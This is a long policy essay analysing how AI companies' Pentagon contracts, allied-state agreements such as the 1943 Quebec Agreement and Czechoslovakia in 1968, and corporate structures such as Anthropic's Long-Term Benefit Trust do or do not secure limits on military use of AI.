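Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare was the company's own rule, so it applied whether or not the law allowed such warfare. A term that merely refers to existing law mostly gives the supplier a second remedy, the right to end the contract over conduct that was already illegal.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, with its date of 25 January 2023 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) raised this problem within days of the deal.

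This became a practical problem on 5 June, when, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No public version of the update is known. If the new directive required less human control, OpenAI would have to argue that its contract, which cites the directive without a date, still referred to the old one.

The March amendment is stronger than the original contract, which barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and so left room for monitoring with some constraints. Under the amendment, the Department shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan,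 2026) believe the law currently lets agencies buy such data and analyse it with AI. OpenAI therefore seems to have obtained at least one limit that the law does not impose.

That limit still has gaps. The word "intentionally" leaves out surveillance that is a by-product of other work. The new text opens with "Consistent with applicable laws," which a government lawyer might read as permission for whatever those laws allow. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI appeared to have a contractual guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance, but warned that unpublished parts of the contract might undermine it.

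### Who controls the filters

Weak contract wording matters less if the supplier can itself block a use. OpenAI says it has kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around its models. It runs the models in the cloud, where it can update the filters, and its security-cleared engineers and researchers take part in the work.

Google reportedly promised to help adjust its filters whenever the government asks. Suppose an analyst tells a model to compile profiles of ten thousand Americans, and a filter blocks the request. OpenAI says it could leave the filter in place even if the Department insisted that the profiles were lawful, but Bullock reads Google's contract as requiring Google to help change it.

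OpenAI's control may be less secure than it sounds, since none of the contract language it published mentions the safety stack. OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run in the cloud and not on the weapon. This assumes that the software making a weapon autonomous must be on board. CSIS argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of the weapon, and such software could run in a distant data centre.

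Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that records released after a lawsuit show the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the phrase did not appear in the signed version of the contract, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). The records do not show whether the Pentagon got what it wanted.

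The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is a more serious threat to OpenAI's position. In it, Trump told national-security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their missions depend on. A company that can tighten its filters at will arguably has that ability. The agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower than a law firm's summary on Mondaq, which describes the targets as companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A contractual limit does not by itself prevent anyone from using a model, so OpenAI's filters are more exposed to the memorandum than Google's statement of intentions. There is no public sign that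 any agency has applied the memorandum to OpenAI.

### Attempts to make the clause standard

Hegseth's order of 9 January was meant to make individual negotiations unnecessary. It gave the Department of War's procurement chief 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." According to Defense One (2026), AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

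LexBlog noted that the Department had not released the new language when it announced the policy. In October it issued standard AI terms, but according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, these cover factual accuracy and ideological neutrality, which come from a separate presidential order.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, published its own draft clause in March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to grant a licence "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing tasks because of their suppliers' discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms, but it would not have required anyone to retrain a model.

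Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA proposed a new version that limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives 19 October as its effective date. Suppliers who objected together during a public consultation won a concession, at least in the June draft, that the Pentagon had refused when Anthropic sought it alone.

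### The Google staff letter and the drone contest

More than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, signed a letter in late April urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on a classified network, so refusal was the only way to be sure it would not contribute to harm. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* puts the count at more than 580 and reports that the signatories included over 20 directors and vice-presidents. About a third of the signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

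Google signed the contract within about a day of the letter. By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, but management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military. In 2018, by contrast, Google had let its Project Maven contract expire after about 4,000 employees petitioned against it. Nolan reports several reasons for the different outcome. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, and a former employee said that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organise. Some employees did not know about the contract. Google had also removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, so the signatories could no longer accuse it of breaking a current promise.

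Google did withdraw from one military project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would turn a commander's spoken words into instructions for a swarm of drones. It had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February that it was pulling out. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing," but The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that records show the decision followed an internal ethics review.

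If the review was the real reason Google withdrew, the company found a limit it could enforce. A company that declines to build a product doesn't have to monitor a classified network or persuade a court that "should not" means "must not." But the limit covers only that product, and the Department may use Google's general-purpose models for any lawful purpose, perhaps including similar work. The contest also continued without Google. A week after the withdrawal, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI was bidding and that OpenAI was taking part only to translate voice commands, not to control drones or select targets.

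### How each acceptance weakens the next refusal

A customer can punish a supplier cheaply only if it can replace the supplier. Suppose a ministry gets $50 million a year of useful work from one company's model. The company refuses to drop a safety limit, and the ministry thinks that making an example of it would be worth $8 million. With no other supplier, expelling the company would cost the ministry $50 million, so it accepts the limit. Then a rival whose model can do 80 percent of the work accepts the ministry's terms. Expulsion would now cost $10 million, which is still too much. When a second rival that can do half of the remaining work also accepts, the cost falls to $5 million, less than the $8 million the ministry expects to gain, so it expels the company.

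Both rivals may sincerely hold the same limit, but each can reason that if it refuses, another company will accept, and it will lose the revenue without protecting anyone. This reasoning becomes more convincing with every company that signs. By May, Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. What had happened to Anthropic gave Google another reason to accept, even though the Department's offer was not itself coercive.

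The events of February fit this account fairly well. Until xAI signed, Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, and officials admitted to Axios that replacing it would be very difficult. As the Pentagon prepared for a break, it sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI and insisted that both allow their models to be used for all lawful purposes. However, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, a source described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal. Hegseth may have been confident that OpenAI would sign, or willing to manage without it, so the timing cannot show that he would have backed down if every developer had refused.

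Undercutting can also hurt the company that does it. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent after the announcement, while Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a time. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. This pressure probably helped produce the March amendment. Google's deal two months later attracted much less attention, and its reported terms are weaker.

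OpenAI tried to reduce the harm to Anthropic. It told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms. If the government had offered those terms, OpenAI's contract might have become a minimum for the industry. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

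Rivals made it easier for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from defence work, but Anthropic has kept many other customers, including public ones. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in October the company announced a discount agreement covering federal, state and local agencies, and that it claims around 500 government organisations use Claude.

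### Whether the law already supplies the limits

Supporters of any-lawful-use clauses argue that the military is already under legal limits and doesn't need a supplier to add more, just as a rifle manufacturer doesn't write the rules of engagement into its sales contract. Hegseth said in January that responsible AI meant AI used "within the laws governing the activities of the department." In NSPM-11, Trump forbade unlawful or unauthorised surveillance and made commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibility for autonomous weapons and contains guidelines to reduce failures. These rules apply whichever company supplies the model, and the officials who enforce them have access to classified facts that no company has.

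This is a good argument against treating an any-lawful-use clause as permission for anything, but a weaker defence of OpenAI's and Google's claims to have kept their own limits. Those limits matter most where the law has gaps or is easy to change. The purchase of Americans' data from brokers is one such gap. The Department can also revise Directive 3000.09, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

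An agency can also keep a prohibition while giving itself the power to waive it. The Department of Homeland Security kept its ban on improper large-scale surveillance in an AI policy that took effect in September 2026. But FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the policy, including its prohibitions. A supplier whose contract merely referred to that policy would have no grounds to complain if the officer waived the ban.

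A statute that closed such gaps would also end the undercutting, because no company could win business by accepting weaker limits. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported that lawmakers were far from passing any such limits. By July, a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not bind the Pentagon.

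## When the subordinate partner is a state

A small state may have fewer alternatives than a software company, which can sell to banks if it dislikes the Pentagon's terms. The state may have no other protector, and it cannot move away from its neighbours. But nobody owns a state and no foreign court can dismiss its government, so an ally that wants the state to drop a promise has to change its own laws, strike a bargain or use force.

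### Security in exchange for freedom of action

Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, questions the common view that states form alliances to combine their armies. In his account, a state wants security (the ability to preserve the parts of the existing order it likes) and autonomy (the ability to change the parts it dislikes). Allies of similar strength usually get the same thing from each other. In an unequal alliance, the weaker state gains security but gives up autonomy, for instance by hosting bases or following its ally's foreign policy. The stronger state gains little from its ally's small army but can act in places it could not reach before. Turney (2017), in *Asymmetric Alliance Treaties*, likewise argues that the two sides sign for different reasons.

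Such bargains are common and durable. According to a blog's *Literature review* (2011), Morrow counted 26 symmetric and 16 asymmetric alliances in the nineteenth century, and 62 symmetric and 60 asymmetric in the twentieth. The asymmetric ones lasted longer on average in both centuries. That doesn't show that the weaker partners were content, since a discontented state will also stay if it has no other protector.

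Morrow's theory is about foreign policy, but it implies that a state's dependence on an ally can weaken its promises to its own voters. Suppose a small state hosts an ally's air base, and its government promises voters that no armed drone will take off from there without parliament's approval. The ally tolerates this while it has little use for armed drones. Then a war breaks out nearby, and the ally hints that it may withdraw the warships that protect the coast. Whether the government can keep its promise now depends on a foreign government that its voters cannot remove. As in the self-enforcement condition for a funder, the ally will tolerate the promise only while it has more to lose than to gain by overriding it.

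The weaker state is rarely helpless, because its ally wants something from it too. In the 1940s, the United States wanted Britain's uranium.

### Britain's right of consent over the atomic bomb

On 19 August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* reproduces their promise not to use the weapon against third parties "without each other's consent." This was entrenchment in the sense used here, because an American president could not lawfully release himself from the promise. But the two sides were already unequal. According to the preamble, the United States had borne far more of the expense, and the agreement let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

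The consent clause was used once. On 30 April 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative on the joint Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need its views on using the bomb. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes only minor discussion between Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister he consulted. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July Wilson gave Britain's agreement to using the bomb against Japan. The Americans followed the procedure, but London had no wish to object, so nobody learned whether they would have accepted a refusal.

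Britain had a second promise, about information. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find an authenticated text, so the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

The promise about information failed first. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department chronology by Arneson, describes this failure. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation." Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. American members of the joint committee replied that the United Nations Charter might require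 them to register any new agreement, which could upset talks on international control. They also doubted that such reactors should be built in a country so exposed to attack. When Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained, Truman said he had understood the memorandum to cover basic science but not the design of plants.

Truman may have been sincere, since the memorandum was only a few lines long and did not mention plants. But the Americans kept changing their objections, and Britain still got no designs.

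Congress then settled the question with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Atomic Archive, 1946). Section 10 prohibited exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also made passing on restricted data to help a foreign nation a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison. Under section 8, only international arrangements made after the Act could prevail over it, so the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements could not. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress discovered the wartime agreement in 1947. If so, most of the legislators who overrode the promise to Britain did not know it existed.

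The Act did not repeal the consent clause, and a president could still have asked London before using the bomb. Ending that obligation required negotiation. In November 1947 Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, met Defense Secretary James Forrestal and two senior senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. Forrestal's notes, *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)*, record that Lovett wanted to scrap the clause and move most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium across the Atlantic. Lovett said the British had wanted the clause partly because they feared reprisals if America used the bomb in Europe. Vandenberg asked whether uranium deliveries could count towards repaying American aid under the Marshall Plan, the programme for rebuilding Europe. He added that if the talks failed, he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

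The talks produced a *modus vivendi*, or interim working arrangement, which replaced the Quebec Agreement on 7 January 1948. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, reported the terms to Congress's atomic energy committee two weeks later. The British delegates had arrived with instructions not to ship any uranium, but midway through the talks they went home to consult and returned willing to give up most of the stockpile. The United States would also receive all the uranium mined in the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, the two sides would share information in agreed areas, though Lovett thought even this part was "heavily loaded in our favor." His lawyers had told him that such an informal arrangement did not need the Senate's approval.

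Lovett said the governments had ended the wartime agreements by mutual consent, and formally they had, but it is harder to judge whether Britain consented freely. Britain had no right to Marshall aid, so by the test applied to the Pentagon's threats, withholding it would have been hard bargaining, not coercion. These records also don't show that anyone put Vandenberg's condition to the British. Lovett said they agreed because he convinced them that no Western country would be safe if America's bomb programme ran short of ore. But Britain badly needed American money and could work out for itself that refusing might put the aid at risk. In 1954, when the 1948 agreement was still unpublished, an MP asked Churchill, by then prime minister again, whether surrendering the veto had been a condition of the aid, as Vandenberg's published papers asserted. Hansard (1954), the parliamentary record, shows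 that Churchill avoided the question.

The United States had reasonable grounds for ending the clause. Roosevelt had given a foreign government a veto over his country's most powerful weapon without telling Congress, and a president facing an attack might not have had time to consult. Lovett, unlike Roosevelt, negotiated with the knowledge of the relevant committee and departments. But these reasons did not justify leaving Britain with nothing. A right to be consulted, or a veto limited to bombers flying from British soil, would have met much of the American objection.

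Attlee tried to recover some British say over the use of the bomb in December 1950, after Truman's remarks to the press suggested he might use it in the Korean War. At a meeting in Washington, Truman said he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. According to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950), Truman refused, saying that if a man's word was no good, writing it down made it no better.

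Truman's officials disagreed with him about whether a written record mattered. Their briefing paper had advised against any commitment that restricted American action, and the next day they drafted weaker language for the public communiqué. They then asked the British to delete Truman's promise from their minutes, saying he had corrected himself. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

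Parliament knew little of this. Hansard (1951) records an MP still arguing in March 1951 that the wartime agreement gave Britain a right to be consulted, though that agreement had lapsed three years earlier. The clause protected the British public from reprisals, but the public could not have objected to losing this right because both governments kept its terms secret.

The consent clause failed to secure the commitment because Britain, which held the veto, depended on the United States, which the veto was meant to restrain. Britain did better where it controlled something the Americans could not replace. In January 1952, Truman and Churchill publicly agreed that using American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. After Britain had built its own bombs, a 1958 treaty restored the exchange of nuclear information, though Britain never regained the general veto.

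### Czechoslovakia in 1968

The Soviet Union dealt more directly with an ally's promises. In its Action Programme, adopted on 5 April 1968, the Czechoslovak Communist Party under its new leader, Alexander Dubček, promised citizens freer speech, freedom to travel and limits on the secret police. The party did not propose to give up power or leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance.

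The other members objected well before they acted. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Crisis in Czechoslovakia Texts* lists the main documents in order. In July the Soviet Union and four allies told the Czechoslovak leaders in the Warsaw Letter that the situation in their country was unacceptable. The Czechoslovak leaders responded by pledging loyalty to the alliance. On 13 August Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, telephoned Dubček and accused him of failing to bring the press under control and dismiss certain officials, as he had promised at talks two weeks earlier. Dubček replied that such decisions belonged to the party's own bodies and would take time.

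Troops from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August and killed more than a hundred civilians over the following months. Soviet forces seized Dubček and several colleagues and flew them out of the country. The occupiers had wanted to install a friendlier government at once, but almost nobody in Prague would serve in it, so they needed the captured leaders' signatures.

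*Záznam z jednání československé delegace se sovětským vedením v Kremlu* (Czech Academy of Sciences, 1968), the Czechoslovak record of the final session on 26 August, lists eighteen people on the Czechoslovak side and fourteen on the Soviet side, including Andrei Grechko, the defence minister whose forces were occupying the country. Participants received the draft at the start, and the Soviet side proposed approving it page by page. Two of the Czechoslovaks listed, Vasil Biľak and Oldřich Švestka, had secretly signed a letter asking Moscow to intervene. František Kriegel, a reformer who refused to sign the final text, is not listed.

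This text, the Moscow Protocol, was secret. janpalach.cz's *End of Hope* recounts that the delegation agreed, among other things, to disown the emergency party congress that had met in Prague during the invasion and to accept control of the press. The public communiqué, printed in The Press' *Communique Text* (1968), was gentler. It described talks held in "frankness, comradeship and friendship," and Rostow's *Czech-Soviet communique after the meeting in Moscow* (1968) noted that it called for a gradual withdrawal of troops. On 16 October the two governments signed a treaty allowing some Soviet forces to stay "temporarily," and the last of them left in 1991.

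Dubček stayed in office for almost eight months and helped dismantle his own programme by carrying out parts of the protocol. In April 1969, after anti-Soviet riots, the party replaced him with Gustáv Husák, who had attended the Moscow talks and who reversed most of the remaining reforms.

This is one of the clearest overrides in the public record. Dubček had already made concessions to Brezhnev and might have slowed the reforms on his own, but nothing suggests that he would have abandoned them. Moscow also prevailed through coercion. The Warsaw Treaty itself promised respect for its members' independence, so Czechoslovakia was entitled not to be invaded, and its captive leaders had no reasonable alternative to signing. Soviet leaders may really have feared that the reforms would spread or open a gap in their defences against West Germany. But controlling Czechoslovak newspapers did little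 to protect the border, and Prague had offered to remain loyal on defence.

### Overriding by agreement and by force

Washington and Moscow both wanted a signed document. A signature puts the weaker state on record as consenting, much as Hassabis's name on Google's 2025 post did for DeepMind, and gives its government reasons not to reopen the matter. What a government told its negotiators to accept before the talks is better evidence of its willingness than the signature. Britain's negotiators gave much more than they had been told to accept.

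The two methods leave the subordinate state with different amounts of control. The British gave up their say over the American bomb but kept control at home. Attlee's government continued its own bomb programme with less ore and less information, and it could still bargain for renewed cooperation later. The Czechoslovak government lost the power to keep promises to its own citizens.

Force is also harder to hide. By the morning of 21 August everybody knew what had happened in Prague, and the invasion damaged the Soviet Union's standing even among foreign communist parties. The *modus vivendi* did almost no damage to the United States' reputation, because so few people knew of it. Moscow tried to use the publicity. In September the Soviet party's newspaper, *Pravda*, set out what became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, that no socialist state was free to act in ways that endangered socialism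 elsewhere. Other allies could conclude that their own promises of reform were conditional too.

### How often allies keep their promises

Two cases cannot show how reliable alliances are in general. The best-known figure comes from *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000), which found that allies did what they had promised 74.5 percent of the time when a war between 1816 and 1944 triggered an obligation. An earlier count had found that states fought beside their allies in only 27 percent of wars, but many treaties do not require that. A state that has promised to stay neutral keeps its promise by not fighting, and one that has promised help against a particular enemy has no obligation in a war against another. The 2000 study therefore compared what each ally did with what its treaty required.

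*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found a lower rate. States kept their commitments about half the time, 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. Modern alliances may be more valuable than the later figure implies. An enemy is more likely to attack a state whose allies look unreliable, so wars test the weakest commitments most often, and an alliance that deters an attack is never counted.

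Both studies examine whether allies help each other in war, and they show how much the answer depends on which promises one counts and when. Neither measures whether a weaker state can keep a promise to its own public when its ally objects, which matters most here.

Even a high compliance rate might mean little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that states mostly sign agreements requiring little more than they would have done anyway. For example, a state that promises to cut its forces by 2 percent when its budget already requires a 3 percent cut will comply perfectly without changing its plans. The important measure is an agreement's depth, which is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. Deep agreements give states more reason to cheat and so need stronger penalties.

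The Quebec clause fits the argument that states promise only what they already intend to do. The Americans complied with it in 1945, the only time it applied, when Britain wanted what they wanted. Once it might have constrained them, they began trying to remove it. But the objection has limits, because if states promised only what they already intended, the later study would not have found so many broken promises. Circumstances change after a treaty is signed, and a promise that was easy to keep can become hard to keep.

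### American pressure on allied AI rules

The Labour Party won Britain's 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. In February 2025, the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* cited three Labour sources who said that a bill originally planned for before Christmas would not appear before the summer. Ministers reportedly worried that the bill might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June, the newspaper reported that ministers had delayed the bill again because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

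No published document shows Washington asking Britain to drop the bill. The nearest thing to a signal is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, in which he warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration, though a government spokesperson denied that it was following Washington. By then the bill had already missed its Christmas date, and the government had other reasons to wait, including hopes for economic growth and an unresolved dispute with musicians and writers over training data. On this evidence, the delay was a reversal, probably encouraged by Britain's dependence on Washington, rather than an override.

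Washington's demands on the European Union are much better documented. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies, and told officials to examine the EU's laws on digital markets and online content. In August he threatened countries that kept such rules with additional tariffs and limits on chip exports. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that they would have to reconsider their digital rules if they wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

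These threats were aimed mainly at digital taxes, competition law and content moderation. The EU's AI Act is a separate law, although Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that American officials had also pressed Brussels over the voluntary code that helps developers comply with it. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. These were sufficient reasons for a delay, though American pressure may have made it easier to propose.

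The EU also resisted when it had the means. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and in September it fined Google €2.95 billion despite Trump's threats. American companies want access to its market of about 450 million people, which makes the EU a much less dependent partner than Britain was in 1947.

The tariff threats were coercive to the extent that they broke trade agreements. The United States has promised other members of the World Trade Organization not to raise many tariffs above agreed levels. American officials answer that the EU broke the bargain first by writing rules that fall mostly on American firms. They are right about who bears the burden, since five of the seven companies the EU had designated as digital "gatekeepers" by 2025 were American. Whether the EU broke the bargain is a question for a trade tribunal, which could rule against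 one competition rule without giving Washington any claim over European safety law.

### When dominance enforces a safeguard

A stronger partner can also make a weaker one accept safeguards it would not have adopted alone. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the rulers of the United Arab Emirates. American legislators had worried that G42's dealings with Chinese companies would give China access to advanced American technology. Because exporting the most powerful AI chips required an American licence, the US government could set terms for a deal between two private companies.

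The American and Emirati governments helped negotiate a binding assurance agreement that accompanied the investment. According to press reports, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft has since described requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and checks on who uses the computers. In November 2025 it said it had received licences under President Biden to ship the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and licences under President Trump to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. The same month, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

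G42's promises are easier to believe than most of those examined so far, because Washington can easily punish a breach. Data centres need new chips every few years, G42 badly wants them, and the Commerce Department can refuse the next licence without going to court. G42 was also free to refuse the conditions, since it had no right to American technology, so they were a bargain between the two sides even though G42 had to give up valuable Chinese partners.

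The safeguards nevertheless follow the dominant party's priorities. Washington's main concern was that China might obtain the chips or use them remotely. Microsoft and G42 also spoke of responsible AI, but the full agreement is not public. A resident of Abu Dhabi who feared surveillance could not check whether the agreement protected her or ask anyone to enforce it. Only the Emirati side risks losing its licence. If a future American administration cared more about selling chips than guarding them, it could drop the conditions, and G42 would have no reason to object.

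## Company structures that limit a parent's or investor's control

The safeguards at G42 last only as long as the US government wants them. A company can try to avoid that weakness by taking certain decisions out of its owner's or investors' control. It can write a public purpose into its charter, let outsiders elect some of its directors, or sign an agreement that reserves those decisions for a separate board. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for such an arrangement and never got it.

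To see how much protection such a structure gives, suppose the funder in the invented case agrees that three guardians may veto any release before the six-week test is complete. The value of their veto depends on four questions:

- Who can amend the structure? If the funder can rewrite the agreement alone, it can delete the veto the day before a launch.
- Who appoints the guardians? If the funder does, it can wait for their terms to end and choose people who care less about the test.
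- Who can go to court? If only the funder has standing, meaning the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court, nobody can challenge a release that the guardians forbade.
- Who controls the money? If the funder pays the laboratory month by month, the guardians may win every vote and still run out of computing power.

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its stockholders, although courts give them wide latitude in how. Since 2013 Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's named benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

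A public benefit corporation's legal form protects directors who want to keep an expensive promise. If the invented laboratory had this form, its directors could give up $30 million in profit to finish the test, and an investor who sued them for it would have great difficulty winning. They could also refuse the highest bid for the company if the bidder planned to stop testing.

Public benefit corporation status does much less to make directors keep a promise they would rather break. Under the statute, directors meet the balancing duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that someone of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A decision to release after two weeks to stay ahead of a careless rival would probably meet that standard. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report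 or let an outsider check it unless its charter requires it to.

The public cannot sue over the balance, because the directors owe no duty to a person merely for having an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

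Anthropic's stock-market listing therefore reduced the shareholding needed to sue its directors for neglecting safety or profit. Before the listing, a lawsuit required 2 percent of the company, which was worth roughly $19 billion in May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and at that price about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough. A medium-sized charity could now afford to sue over safety, though a hedge fund could just as easily sue over profit.

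This company form does almost nothing to protect a subsidiary from its parent. If the parent owns all the shares, then as the only stockholder it is the only party that could sue over an early release that it ordered.

A company can also give up benefit corporation status fairly easily. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 a majority of the voting stock has been enough unless the charter requires more. Elon Musk formed xAI as a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law, and the company gave up the status in May 2024. The public learned of it more than a year later, when CNBC found the filing.

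### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation still elect its directors, so investors who dislike how the board balances its duties can replace it. Anthropic set up a trust to take over part of that power. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

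The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which pays no dividends and is mainly used to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this power was to grow in stages, from electing one of five directors to electing three. By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four.

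The trust acts only through the directors it elects. If an investor persuaded management to release a dangerous model early, the trustees could not forbid it themselves, but they could ask their directors to stop it and replace any who refused. They would also have to go through their directors to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The company must also warn the trust before certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier version of the charter gave the trust five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power, which is very little time to find and elect new directors.

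Guardians who can appoint a majority of a company's board can lose that majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October, five months after one of its directors resigned. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and a representative of the investors. Dario Amodei had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted management.

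Large corporate investors have even less say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a non-voting Class N stock held mainly by "strategic business partners." If such a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to ordinary voting stock. A cloud company can therefore invest billions of dollars in Anthropic and later sell its stake at full value without voting for the board.

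The public offering moved control towards the founders. Their new holding company, Founder LLC, owns one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that each of the seven founders has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct that majority. They could elect all three directors even if every public investor voted against them. If the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary stockholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

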